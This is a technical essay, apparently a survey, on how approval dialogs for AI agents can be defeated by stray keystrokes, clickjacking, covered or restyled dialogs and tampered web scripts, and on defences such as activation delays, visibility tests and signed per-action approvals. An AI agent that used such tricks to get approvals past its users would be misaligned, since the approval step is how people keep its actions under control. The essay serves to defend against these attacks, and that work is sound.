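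Delays raise accessibility questions too. Ruderman noted that they conflict with a W3C guideline on interfaces that depend on timing, and that they might not protect disabled users adequately. A person who sees only a magnified part of the screen may need well over a second to find the dialog, so an accessibility setting that lengthens the delay would help. Another contributor pointed out that a countdown inside a disabled button confuses screen reader users because the text keeps changing. The button's label should therefore stay the same during the delay.

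Ignoring key repeats is less controversial. Before Mozilla changed Firefox, its engineers asked a colleague who worked on accessibility whether anybody needed repeated presses of these shortcuts, and he knew of no reason to support them.

### Approval keys in current agents

Coding agents are the clearest examples of approval by keyboard, because many of them run in a terminal, where the user types nearly everything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the default keys in a confirmation dialog used to be Y or Enter to approve and N or Escape to refuse. Y and N are the kind of single-letter shortcut that Ruderman's page exploited, and a user could press either by accident while typing an instruction.

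Anthropic removed Y and N from the default shortcuts in version 2.1.280. A dialog that displays Y and N as its keys still accepts them. Some users who customised their keys earlier also keep the old shortcuts until they delete them from their settings file. Even with the old shortcuts, pressing either letter types it normally while a text field has the focus. The danger is greatest when a dialog takes the focus away from that field. Anthropic mentions only the letters in its note on the change, so Enter presumably still approves.

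A different shortcut can affect every later approval. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab switches to the next permission mode, and the modes can include bypassPermissions, depending on what the user has enabled. The shortcut also works while a confirmation dialog is open. In most programs, Shift+Tab moves the focus to the previous button, so a user who navigates by keyboard might press it out of habit and change the mode by mistake.

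CodeBuddy's *Interactive Mode* describes a riskier order for another coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, in which a single key press switches from the default mode to bypassPermissions. Claude Code's documented order goes from the default mode to one for accepting edits, and includes bypassPermissions only for users who have enabled it. CodeBuddy's designers seem to have recognised the general problem, since they keep another mode, dontAsk, out of the keyboard cycle.

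Claude in Chrome asks for approval with buttons in its side panel. A user can usually press a focused button from the keyboard, so it matters which button has focus when the dialog opens and whether the panel takes focus from the page. The "Always allow actions on this site" button deserves more protection than the others, because a single accidental press approves actions the agent has not yet proposed.

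Browser agents are less exposed to precisely timed attacks than the install dialogs of 2004 were. Ruderman's page could open a dialog at an exact moment, but a page that tries to provoke an agent into asking for approval has to wait several seconds for the model's output, and the delay varies from one step to the next. Matching the dialog to one letter of a captcha would therefore be difficult. Attacks that rely on the user holding down a key or pressing Enter repeatedly don't need such precision, so they remain practical wherever a key can approve.

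Accidents may be more common than attacks. When an agent pauses only occasionally, as Claude in Chrome does by default, the user doesn't expect a question and may well be typing somewhere else when one arrives.

### A keyboard design for approval dialogs

The advice from Ruderman, Lawrence and Chromium fits together fairly well. An approval dialog that people can operate safely from the keyboard would follow these rules:

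- Deny has the focus when the dialog opens, and Escape refuses at any time.
- Allow ignores key repeats and stays disabled until the user has released every key.
- No single key approves. The user moves the focus to Allow and then presses Enter, or uses a reserved combination.
- Allow works only after a delay, which restarts whenever the dialog gains focus, moves or changes its text, and whenever the user presses or releases a key that isn't part of approving.
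- Each request starts its own delay, even if the software reuses the same window.
- Lasting permissions and changes of approval mode need a second step in a different place.

The delay rule can be written as a condition. Let *d* be the length of the delay. Allow becomes active when no key is down and

now ≥ max(*t*shown, *t*focus, *t*change, *t*key) + *d*

Here *t*shown is when the dialog appeared, *t*focus is when it last gained focus, *t*change is when it last moved or changed its text, and *t*key is when the user last pressed or released a key. Tab, Shift+Tab and the approving keys don't count towards *t*key, because otherwise the user would have to wait again after selecting Allow.

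Suppose *d* is one second and the dialog about the lease appears at 0 while the user is typing. They notice it and release the last key at 400 ms, then switch to another program to check the landlord's address. The dialog regains focus at 6,000 ms, so Allow becomes active at 7,000 ms. If the user had stayed in the dialog, Allow would have become active at 1,400 ms. If they had kept typing without looking up, Allow would have stayed inactive as long as they paused for less than a second between keys.

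Leaving Tab out of the count partly reopens the gap Ruderman described, since a game could still have the user press Tab and then Enter. The developer can close it by requiring a pause of about half a second between selecting Allow and pressing it. People who rely on the keyboard would notice that pause on every approval, but it may be enough to require it only for the most serious actions.

If Deny is selected, a stray Enter refuses the action. This is a nuisance but does no harm, as long as the agent stops and tells the user that it did not send the email. The agent should not look for another way to send it.

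The Allow button should also look disabled during the delay. Alqabandi's bug report led Mozilla's engineers to compare a prompt that silently ignored early clicks with an older one that displayed a countdown. One engineer observed that the more often a button doesn't work, the more important it is to show that it's disabled. A short fixed sentence, such as "Available in a moment, to prevent accidental approval", would address Cook's complaint without a countdown.

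The timer has to run somewhere that page scripts cannot reach. If the dialog is part of a web page, a script in that page can enable the button early. The agent's own software can at least record when it requested approval and reject a "yes" that arrives before the delay *d* has passed. This blocks a user who approves too quickly, but a script that forges the answer can wait until *d* has passed.

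Terminals need a different version of the design because they normally send a program a stream of characters without reporting when a key is released, so a held Y looks like repeated presses. Characters the user typed before the dialog appeared may also still be unread. A coding agent can discard this unread input when it opens the dialog, then ignore everything except a refusal until no characters have arrived for a second. After that, it can ask the user to type a whole word, such as "send", and press Enter.

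## Approval dialogs that are framed, covered or hard to see

An activation delay gives the user time to notice an approval dialog, but it does not help if a web page has hidden the dialog or covered the important part. Some defenders therefore want a dialog to accept a click only if the user could see all of it, in its proper surroundings, before clicking.

In 2012, Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, in *Clickjacking*, set this view out in detail. They traced clickjacking to a single cause, which is that the attacker shows the user a sensitive button out of context. Their remedy was for the browser to deliver a click to such a button only under three conditions:

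- The user can see the whole element, with nothing over it and no part cut off.
- The pointer on the screen is the real one.
- The user has had enough time to take in what the screen shows.

The first condition has to apply to more than the Allow button. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that covers the recipient and amount on a payment form but leaves the Pay button visible. In the lease dialog, the landlord's address needs the same protection as the Allow button.

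The three conditions don't stop a page from persuading users with misleading text around an untouched dialog. Huang and colleagues exclude that kind of attack from their aims.

### Refusing to appear in another site's frame

Clickjacking usually begins when a hostile page embeds another site in a frame. The other site can prevent this by sending the browser an X-Frame-Options header, which either forbids framing or allows it only by pages of the same origin. The newer frame-ancestors rule also lets the site list which other origins may frame it. This rule is part of Content Security Policy, a set of restrictions that a site asks the browser to enforce on its pages.

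If an agent's approval dialogs appear in a chat page, that page should forbid framing. A hostile page that tries to embed the chat then gets an empty or failed frame with no Allow button. Forbidding framing has no drawback unless the maker wants the chat to work inside other sites.

Sites used to rely on scripts that checked whether their page was inside a frame. Researchers found ways around many of these scripts, and Kaminsky, Huang and Maone (2016) point out in *User Interface Security and the Visibility API* that they depended on browser behaviour not designed for security. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) covered about two million web pages and found that only about 15% of sites had any protection. That figure is too old to describe the web today.

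Framing rules can only allow or forbid framing, so they can't protect an element that has to work inside other people's pages, such as Facebook's Like button. A list of trusted sites fails if one of those sites is hostile or compromised. Framing rules also don't apply to separate windows. Google's consent window for account access, which Huang and colleagues copied for one of their experiments, forbids framing, but a page can still open it as a pop-up. An extension with the right permissions can also remove a site's framing rules.

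### Cookies that stay out of frames

A site usually recognises a signed-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and returns with each request. The site can use a setting called SameSite to tell the browser not to send the cookie with requests that another site causes, including requests to load a page in a frame. Chrome applies a version of this restriction by default.

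If a page at news.example frames mail.example, the webmail page then loads signed out. The attacker can still lay a decoy over it, but the user's click lands on a login form instead of a Send button. This protection is a useful second layer because it works even on a page where a developer forgot the framing rule.

Sites that are meant to work inside frames have to turn off the SameSite restriction on cookies. In its default setting, the restriction still lets a page in a pop-up window load with the user signed in, because a window is not a frame. Browsers also apply it by site, which is broader than an origin, so a flawed page at notes.mail.example could still frame a signed-in page from mail.example. An extension's approval dialog may not depend on cookies, in which case the restriction doesn't protect it.

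### The W3C's attempt at a general rule

The W3C tried to protect buttons that have to appear inside other sites. Under W3C's *User Interface Security Directives for Content Security Policy* (2014), a site could ask the browser to guard a page or an element with a rule called input-protection. The browser would then check each click before delivering it:

1. It compares what the screen shows in the protected area with how that area looks when drawn alone.
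2. It checks that the area has stayed unchanged for a minimum time, 800 ms unless the site chooses another value.
3. If either check fails, it cancels the click and reports the failure to the site.

A site could also run the rule in a trial mode, where the browser delivered the click but flagged it as unsafe.

The image comparison came from two earlier systems. ClearClick, part of the NoScript add-on for Firefox, checked clicks on any frame from another origin. Its false alarms gave users another prompt to confirm. InContext, a prototype that Huang and colleagues built for Internet Explorer 9, checked only the elements that a site marked as sensitive. It added about 31 ms to a click in the slowest case they measured, which few people would notice.

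By 2016 the W3C draft had dropped the comparison, for two reasons according to Kaminsky and colleagues. The graphics processor that draws the screen receives instructions quickly but is slow to send the finished picture back. Exact information about what is on the screen could also leak one site's content to another through small timing differences.

Their replacement, the Visibility API, had the browser lift a protected frame above everything else in the page before drawing it, so that nothing in the page could cover the frame and there would be no need to inspect the picture afterwards. The frame could not grow beyond the space the surrounding page had given it, so that an advertisement could not use the feature to take over the screen. The browser would also tell the frame how much of it was showing.

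The June 2016 draft is still the latest published version and never became a finished standard. Browsers adopted frame-ancestors, which is now part of the main Content Security Policy standard, but not input-protection or the lifting of frames. Chrome later shipped a related test that lets a dialog in a frame detect whether something is covering it, but the dialog can't make the browser uncover it.

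### Asking the browser whether anything covers the dialog

W3C's *Intersection Observer* (2023) is a draft specification for detecting where an element is relative to the visible part of a page. The first version reports only whether an element has scrolled into view. According to MDN's *IntersectionObserver*, this version can't detect whether another element partly covers it, or whether the page has made it faint or distorted. Version 2 adds an option that checks for all of these.

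A dialog in a frame can use version 2 to decide whether to accept a click. Let *v* be the time when the dialog last became fully visible, and *d* the minimum time it must stay that way. The dialog accepts a click only if it is still visible and

now ≥ *v* + *d*

If anything covers the dialog, the count restarts once the dialog is uncovered. With *d* set to 800 ms, this gives developers much of what the 2014 draft offered.

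The check errs towards reporting an element as hidden. According to MDN, it may do so when the page has made the element only slightly transparent. An add-on that recolours pages for easier reading could therefore disable Allow by accident. The check also takes a lot of computation, so the browser limits how often it reports, and news of a change may reach the dialog slightly late.

Uneven support is the larger problem for an agent that works in several browsers. Web Platform DX's *Intersection observer visibility tracking* lists the test as available in Chrome since April 2019 and Edge since January 2020. Neither Firefox nor Safari had it in March 2026. Where the test is missing, the agent should assume the dialog is hidden and request approval somewhere else.

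somamine7 (2023), in *Support Intersection Observer V2 (isVisible)*, asked the WebKit team to add the test to Safari's engine and claimed that it had "effectively solved clickjacking". That is too strong. The test does not detect a false pointer, and it does not cover an attack that relies on a new window appearing at the right moment. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* presents the feature as tracking visibility "as a human would define it", but an element can be in full view of a person who never notices it.

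### Dialogs inserted into a hostile page

All of these defences depend on the dialog being separate from the hostile page. But an extension can insert its dialog straight into the page the user is visiting. X-Frame-Options and frame-ancestors don't help then, because no site is framing another, and the page's own scripts can alter how the dialog looks.

Password managers work this way when they offer to fill in a login. Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, found that a single click anywhere on an attacker's website could, under certain conditions, give away stored logins, one-time codes and credit card details (The Hacker News, 2025). He tested eleven password managers, including 1Password, Bitwarden, iCloud Passwords and LastPass. Only some of the vendors had released fixes by the time he presented the research at the DEF CON 33 conference in August 2025.

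Tóth says the technique would also work against other types of extension. Those plausibly include browser agents that show their approval dialogs inside web pages. A password manager's offer to fill in a login is in effect a small approval dialog, because the user's click authorises the release of a secret.

An extension can try to protect its dialog by checking whether the page has restyled it. Huang and colleagues rejected such checks as unreliable in 2012, because attackers could cover an element in several ways that the checks would miss. A vendor who blocks one way of hiding a dialog still has to look for others.

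Users can't solve the problem by avoiding suspicious websites either. In a note for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, Koo wrote that the attack could also come from a compromised trusted site. Koo added that products differ in how much control users have over this behaviour.

An extension that has to show something in the page can put it in a frame from the extension's own origin, but the page can still cover or shrink that frame. The extension can't forbid framing, because that would block its own frame. The visibility test is best suited to this situation, though the side panel is still the safer place for approvals.

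### Experiments with delays, freezing and highlighting

Huang and colleagues tested both attacks and defences on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In February 2012 they offered 25 cents for a task of about a minute, using harmless copies of the sensitive buttons. They assigned people at random to 27 groups, each with a different combination of attack and defence. They had 2,064 participants after excluding repeat participants and, in tests that required people to be signed in to Facebook, anyone whose sign-in they could not confirm.

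One attack used a false pointer, so that a click meant for a "skip this ad" link landed on a webcam prompt. Another opened a consent window between the two clicks of a double-click. The third had people play a game of clicking targets as fast as they could, then replaced one target with a Like button.

| Attack | Defence | Participants who clicked the sensitive button |
|---|---|---|
| False pointer | None | 43% |
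| False pointer | No custom pointers | 16% |
| False pointer | Surroundings freeze when the real pointer comes within 20 pixels | 4% |
| False pointer | Freezing, with the surroundings darkened as well | 2% |
| Double-click | None | 47% |
| Double-click | 250 ms delay | 2% |
| Double-click | 500 ms delay | 1% |
| Double-click | Pointer must leave the window and come back | 0% |
| Fast game with a false pointer | None | 92% |
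| Fast game with a false pointer | 500 ms delay, pointer must re-enter, surroundings freeze | 16% |
| Fast game with a false pointer | The same, with the surroundings darkened | 13% |
| Fast game with a false pointer | The same three defences, plus 500 ms after the pointer enters | 4% |
| Fast game with a false pointer | The same three defences, plus 1,000 ms after the pointer enters | 1% |

The result for freezing is impressive, since 5% of people clicked the webcam button even when the page made no attempt to trick them. Freezing stops the false pointer along with everything else outside the protected area, so people notice where the real one is. When freezing was used without a margin, 15% of people still clicked, presumably because some had begun to click before they noticed anything.

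Highlighting the dialog by darkening everything around it added no measurable benefit. Once the surroundings froze, so few people still fell for the false pointer that the groups were too small to show a further improvement. In the fast game, the drop from 16% to 13% could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues found the effect jarring and saw no evidence that it was worth the annoyance.

A short delay nearly eliminated the double-click attack. Without a defense, the attack succeeded against 47% of people, but that figure probably understates the danger, because many people escaped only when the window took more than half a second to open. Huang and colleagues preferred requiring the pointer to leave and re-enter instead of adding a delay, because this doesn't make careful users wait.

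The figures for the fast game count only people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the Like button. Many others stopped, moved the pointer around the button and then clicked anyway. When they are included, 63% of participants clicked the button even with the longest delay. A visibility rule can stop unintended clicks, but it doesn't stop someone who has seen the button and wants to get on with the game.

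For two further groups, the only trick was the game itself, in which the sensitive button appeared as the next target. Of the 71 people who saw a webcam Allow button, 69 clicked it. This is worrying for approval dialogs because a user who has just approved ten harmless steps may be clicking in a similar rhythm.

### Buttons in full view that people did not notice

The W3C drafts are based on the assumption that users will have seen a button if it has been in view for long enough. Akhawe, He and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in *Clickjacking Revisited* with five short games designed to get the player to press a copy of Facebook's Like button. Nothing covered the button, and all of it was visible for at least a second before the click, longer than the W3C's default of 800 ms.

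The games exploited different limits of human perception and movement. One kept the player's eyes on one corner of the screen while the pointer was in another. Others had the player click rapidly in a practised sequence, click a fast-moving target or click when a colour changed. The most successful briefly misled the player about which way the pointer was moving.

| What the game exploited | Players counted | Clicked the button |
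|---|---|---|
| Confusion about the pointer's movement | 71 | 99% |
| Weak vision at the edge of the eye | 86 | 55% |
| A colour that signalled when to click | 62 | 53% |
| Misjudging a fast-moving target | 79 | 29% |
| A practised sequence of clicks | 90 | 20% |

The study had 568 participants, but these rates leave out the 180 who said they had clicked the button knowingly. With them in the totals, the share who clicked without meaning to ranges from about 17% to 57%. The exclusions also rely on what people said afterwards. Huang and colleagues used the same questions in 2012 and found that the answers often contradicted their logs. The study had no comparison group that played without an attack. Even the lower figures show that users don't always notice a visible button.

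A delay of less than a second would not have blocked these clicks. Akhawe and colleagues also doubted the stricter rule that makes the pointer rest on the button for a set time, because the pointer was already resting there in the game that kept the player's eyes elsewhere. They argued that a page could get users accustomed to a highlighting effect before the real one appeared, and could train them to move the pointer out and back. They didn't test any of these defences against their games, and they didn't examine freezing the surroundings.

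The only defence they thought strong enough was a second click in a place the user can't predict, because a confirmation that always appears in the same spot could become part of a practised sequence. They acknowledged that websites had been unwilling to burden users with two clicks, and Facebook asked for a second click only when it already suspected fraud. Most alternatives rely on a pointer, so they work poorly or not at all on a touch screen.

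A later experiment, not a direct replication, used browsers' real permission prompts. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Tricking Johnny into Granting Web Permissions*, asked 120 students, in three groups of 40, to play a game that rewarded fast clicking. Partway through, the page requested webcam access, and the browser's prompt appeared where the student was clicking.

| Browser | Delay on the prompt | Students who clicked Allow |
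|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Android | No | 95% |
| Safari on a Mac | No | 72% |
| Chrome on a Mac | Yes, a short one | 47% |

The groups used different browsers and devices, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. These mistimed clicks happened even though the prompts belonged to the browser and the page couldn't cover or alter them.

The delay was much less effective here than in 2012, when 250 ms stopped nearly everyone, probably because a double-click ends after two clicks, whereas these students kept clicking until the delay had run out. After Hazhirpasand and colleagues reported the problem, Google changed desktop Chrome to ignore clicks on the prompt until the user had paused for a second. The mobile version had no such protection at the time.

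None of the three studies tested an AI agent's approval dialog. Their participants were playing games or trying to finish a quick paid task, and they could click the sensitive buttons without reading anything. Someone who wants a lease to reach the right landlord has a reason to stop and look, so the rates for approval dialogs could be much lower. They could also be higher among people who approve dozens of actions a day.

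### The lease dialog inside another page

Suppose the agent is preparing the lease email in one tab while the user reads an article at news.example in another. How much these defences help depends on where the agent's maker puts the approval dialog.

| Where the dialog appears | Framing rules | Cookie restrictions | Visibility test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's chat page, in its own tab | Stop news.example from embedding the chat | Sign the user out of any embedded copy | Rarely needed |
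| A frame from the agent's own origin, inside news.example | No help, because the agent needs the frame | May sign the user out of the real dialog too | Useful in Chrome and Edge |
| An element inserted directly into news.example | No effect | No effect | Unreliable, because the page's scripts can interfere |
| The extension's side panel | Not needed if web pages can't embed the panel's files | Not needed | Not needed |

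If the approval dialog is part of a browser extension, the developer should check which of the extension's files web pages are allowed to embed, and leave the dialog off that list.

The second row needs the most care. The address, the attachment's name and both buttons should be in one frame, and the test should apply to the whole frame. If the developer tests only the Allow button, news.example can cover the address without failing the test. The frame also needs a minimum size, because the page could otherwise shrink it until the address scrolls out of sight.

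Suppose *d* is 800 ms and the dialog becomes fully visible at 0 ms. A script covers the address at 2,000 ms and removes the cover at 2,500 ms. A click on Allow at 3,000 ms fails because the dialog has been clear for only 500 ms. A click at 3,400 ms would succeed, since the dialog has then been clear for 900 ms. By then the user has had another chance to read the address, although the experiments give little assurance that they will.

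If a page has just covered an approval dialog, there is good reason to stop trusting that page. The agent could withdraw the request and ask again in its side panel instead of waiting for the cover to disappear. Answering in a different place would be close to the second click that Akhawe and colleagues recommended, and only users on pages that interfere with the dialog would need this extra step. An accidental overlap, such as a cookie notice sliding over the frame, would delay the user by a few seconds.

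## Tying an approval to the exact action on a separate device or channel

Delays and visibility tests make it more likely that a click on Allow is deliberate, but the agent's software receives only a "yes" that isn't tied to a particular email. A script that can send the "yes" itself, or change the email after the click, doesn't need to interfere with the button.

Some defenders would therefore replace the "yes" with a signed statement about one action, for example "send this text and this file to this address, once, before 14:05". Only the holder of a secret key can compute a digital signature for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the user's secret key is on a phone, a script in a web page can't produce the signature. The script also can't reuse an existing signature for a different email, because the signature is valid only for the message the phone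 signed.

A signature doesn't prove that the user knew what they were signing. If a script shows the user one email and sends the phone another, the result is a valid approval of the wrong email. Under the principle "what you see is what you sign", the device that holds the key should display the action and sign the same data it displays.

### What a passkey signs

Many users already own a device that can sign, because passkeys rely on signing. Passkeys use the WebAuthn standard, whose third version is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). When a user registers with a site, the site stores a public key. The matching secret key stays in an authenticator, which may be part of the user's computer, a USB key or a phone.

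To get a signature, the site and the browser go through these steps:

1. The site's server creates a challenge, which is a large random number, and sends it to the page.
2. A script in the page passes the challenge to the browser and asks for a signature.
3. The browser writes the challenge and the page's origin into a record called the client data.
4. The browser sends the authenticator a hash of that record. A hash is a short value computed from data in such a way that any change to the data gives a different result.
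5. The user touches the authenticator, and may also have to give a PIN or fingerprint.
6. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own, and the server checks the result.

If *k* is the secret key, *c* the client data, *a* the authenticator's own data and H the hash function, the signature is

*s* = Sign(*k*, *a* followed by H(*c*))

The blog ImperialViolet explains that every attempt has a new challenge, so a signature that a malicious script steals quickly becomes useless. The origin stops a hostile site from passing off a signature made for its own page as one made for mail.example.

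The authenticator's data includes two flags. The user-presence flag means that someone touched the device or did something equivalent. The user-verification flag means that the device also checked a PIN, a password or a fingerprint. Both are better evidence of a person than isTrusted, since a program that controls the browser can produce a trusted click but not a fingerprint. The user-verification flag doesn't identify the person, because several people may have enrolled fingerprints on the same device.

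Neither flag records what the user understood. W3C defines user consent as agreement that includes "reading and understanding prompts", but the authenticator receives only a hash of the client data, so it can't show the user what the hash represents. In W3C's example of signing in with a phone, the phone shows the user's accounts and some information about the origin. A user who approved the lease this way would learn that mail.example had requested a signature, but would see nothing about the landlord.

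Computing the WebAuthn challenge from the email ties the signature to the email the server receives, which may differ from the one the user sees. A script in the webmail page could send the server an attacker's address while the page still shows the landlord's. The server would then compute the challenge from the attacker's version, and the user's touch on the phone would produce a valid signature for it. Lundberg (2022), an editor of the WebAuthn standard, noted that a WebAuthn ceremony does not necessarily resist code injected into the legitimate site.

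The standards blog self-issued names a "raw signing" extension to WebAuthn as a next step. Presumably this would let an authenticator sign other data directly, which would simplify the record, but trustworthy software would still have to display that data.

### A payment dialog that the browser signs

W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) supplies the missing display for payments. The shop's page passes the browser a challenge from the bank, along with the payee, the amount and the card. The browser shows the payment details in its own dialog. If the user agrees, the browser adds them to the client data, and the authenticator signs after checking a fingerprint or PIN. The shop forwards the result to the bank.

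According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passkey standards with W3C, the dialog shows a merchant identifier, the card's logo and last four digits, and the amount. Neither a malicious site nor a script injected into a legitimate one should be able to skip this display or alter what the browser puts in the signed record. The authenticator still signs a hash it can't interpret, so the protection depends on the browser displaying and recording the payment details accurately.

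The browser can't verify the payment details it shows, because they come from the shop. W3C gives the example of a shop that tells the bank a purchase costs $100 but has the browser show $1. The user approves $1, and the signed record contains that amount. The signature is valid, so the bank catches the fraud only if it also compares the signed amount with the $100 the shop is claiming. W3C therefore requires the bank to check the challenge, the page's origin, the payee, the amount and the card.

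A program that controls the browser can also keep the approval dialog from appearing. The draft defines a testing mode in which the browser skips the dialog and acts as though the user had read and accepted it. Browsers are supposed to check that they are running under a testing tool before they allow this mode. An agent that controls the browser through the same interface as a testing tool shouldn't have access to it.

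Secure Payment Confirmation doesn't by itself use a second device, because under the current draft it requests only authenticators built into the device the user is shopping on. It can add a second signature from a key that never leaves that device. Some regulators want this because passkeys often sync between a person's phone and computers, so a passkey alone may not show which device the person used.

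*Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024; last updated May 2026) lists support only in Chrome and Edge. W3C requires two independent implementations before the July 2026 draft can advance, but Chrome and Edge share most of their code. The format also has fields only for payments, so it can't carry an email.

### The European rule on payment codes

European banks have had to link approvals to payments for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls the requirement dynamic linking. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets these conditions:

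- The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid, as Delitz explains.

The rule doesn't require a particular technology. The regulation's introduction (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions that a code could be based on one-time passwords or digital signatures. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. StandICT.eu says Secure Payment Confirmation is another way to comply.

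A bank can tie an approval to one payment without putting a key on the user's phone. It computes a short code for that payment and sends it in a text message with the amount and payee. The user checks that these match the payment they intended, then types the code into the web page. A script in the page can read the code but can use it only for the payment described in the message.

A mail service could do the same with a message such as "Code 481920 sends lease.pdf to landlord@homes.example". This would be cheap and work on any phone, but people can copy six digits without reading the words around them. The service also knows the code, so the code can't later prove to anyone else that the user approved the email.

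### The lease email as a signed approval

Suppose mail.example accepts signed approvals for emails that an agent prepares. The service first puts the whole email into a fixed-format record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Send an email |
| From | The user's account at mail.example |
| To | landlord@homes.example |
| Copies | None |
| Subject and text | The complete wording |
| Attachment | lease.pdf, with a hash of the file's contents |
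| One-time number *n* | A random number chosen by mail.example |
| Expiry *e* | 14:05 today |

The fixed form matters because software can write the same email with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, and each version would have a different hash. Agent payment systems have the same problem. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for shopping agents, requires one standard layout for the data before anyone signs it. According to the specification, ordinary signed requests don't need this because the recipient checks them immediately, whereas a signed approval is kept as evidence of consent.

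Let *R* be the finished record. The approval then works as follows:

1. mail.example sends *R* and the attached file to an approval app on the user's phone.
2. The app checks the file against its hash in *R*, displays the fields and computes *h* = H(*R*).
3. The user reads the address, opens the attachment if they want to, and approves with a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs *h* and returns the signature to mail.example.
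5. Just before sending, mail.example builds a new record *R′* from the email it is about to send, using the same *n* and *e*, and computes *h′* = H(*R′*).
6. It sends the email only if the signature is valid for *h′*, the time is before *e*, and nobody has used *n* before. It then marks *n* as used.

If a script changes landlord@homes.example to another address between steps 4 and 5, *R′* differs from *R*, so their hashes don't match. The signature check then fails and the email is not sent. Other attempts fail for similar reasons, with one exception.

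| What a script attempts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Forges a click on an Allow button | mail.example has no signature, so it sends nothing |
| Changes the recipient after the approval | The hashes don't match |
| Swaps in a different file named lease.pdf | The file's hash changes, so the record's hash changes too |
| Submits the same approval twice | mail.example has already marked *n* as used |
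| Keeps an unused approval until tomorrow | The approval has expired |
| Changes the recipient before the approval | Everything matches, and only the user can catch the change on the phone |

The last attempt shows why the phone needs the whole record. If it received only *h*, the user would be approving a string of digits. Even with the full record, they might not notice a lookalike address such as landIord@homes.example, where a capital I replaces the small L. The app could warn the user that they have never written to this address.

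The final check also has to happen in the service that sends the email. If the agent's software checks the signature and then presses Send in the webmail page, a script in that page can change the draft after the check but before it is sent. A direct connection to the mail service avoids this.

Requiring a signature only for the agent's emails doesn't stop a script in mail.example from sending emails of its own. To prevent that, the service would have to require a signature for every email, including those the user types, and few people would accept this.

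### How an altered page deceived Bybit's signers

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a cold wallet, a store of funds kept apart from everyday trading. The wallet ran on Safe, whose software required several people to sign each transaction. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, Bybit required at least three.

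Investigators from the security companies Sygnia and Verichains reconstructed the attack in outline:

1. The attackers compromised a computer belonging to a Safe developer, according to an interim Sygnia report covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025).
2. On February 19, they appear to have replaced a script file for Safe's website with a malicious version. Richardson (2025), in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*, quotes the time as 15:29:25 UTC.
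3. The script became active only for particular wallet addresses, according to Cyber Security News' *Bybit Hack*, which probably helped it go unnoticed by Safe's other users.
4. On February 21, Bybit's signers reviewed what looked like a routine transfer. The request they signed handed control of the wallet to the attackers.
5. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers removed the script from Safe's site.

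The attackers couldn't remove every copy of the altered script. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that investigators used files saved by Chrome to confirm that the script had been altered.

Bybit published the findings and had an obvious interest in blaming its supplier, Safe, but Safe's own report also traced the attack to a compromised machine, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia had found no break-in at Bybit itself at that stage. The published accounts attribute the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

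Hacken's *Bybit Hack Investigation* found no flaw in the code that controlled the wallet. The code required valid signatures from the right people and received them. The same-origin policy did not block the script because it came from Safe's own site.

Hardware signing did not prevent the theft. A hardware device keeps the secret key where software on the computer can't copy it, but the thieves didn't need a copy. If the device's small screen shows only a hash or a string of code, the signer has to rely on the web page for its meaning, which is called blind signing. A device that could decode the request might have displayed "Replace the code that controls this wallet", giving signers who expected an ordinary transfer a reason to stop.

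Having several signers didn't help, because they all appear to have relied on the same web interface. A second device likewise protects the user only if it decodes the action with its own software. If an agent's phone app loaded its approval dialog from the same server as the chat page, an attacker who altered the file on that server would control what the user saw on both screens.

### Signed authorisations for agents that shop

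The most detailed application of these ideas to AI agents is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what somebody has authorised. Its first version included an Intent Mandate for purchases made while the user is away and a Cart Mandate for a specific basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganises them into a Checkout Mandate, which the shop checks, and a Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money.

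When the user is present, the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent prepares both mandates, each tied to a hash of that signed basket, and passes them to AP2's Trusted Surface, which displays the purchase and obtains the user's signature. The payment company checks the Payment Mandate before it releases anything the agent can pay with. The shop then checks that the hash in the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, so the mandate is useless if the agent alters the price or the goods.

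AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. It lets the shop or the payment company use a language model, but it allows none on the Trusted Surface and requires deterministic code to do all the checking. This rule is sound, but it doesn't address the Bybit attack, in which a script in Safe's web page showed the signers a false transaction without using a language model. The same kind of script could alter an AP2 dialog in a web page unless the developer also isolated the dialog.

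The mandates and their receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute. This would help when a site's records don't show whether the user or the agent pressed a button. It could also hurt a user misled by a false display, because the evidence would be a valid signature on something they never meant to approve.

Early adoption was cautious, with a trust model based on hand-picked lists of approved participants, according to Descope, which sells login software. Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, according to FARIGATE, whose product checks AP2 mandates. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* places AP2 beside TAP, another authorisation protocol, and separate systems for checkout and for moving money. Signed approvals for agents are therefore furthest along in shopping, where the amounts are clear and companies already have to settle disputes. Even there, according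 to AP2's own account, an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job when the user is there to approve the final basket.

### Cost, readability and vague tasks

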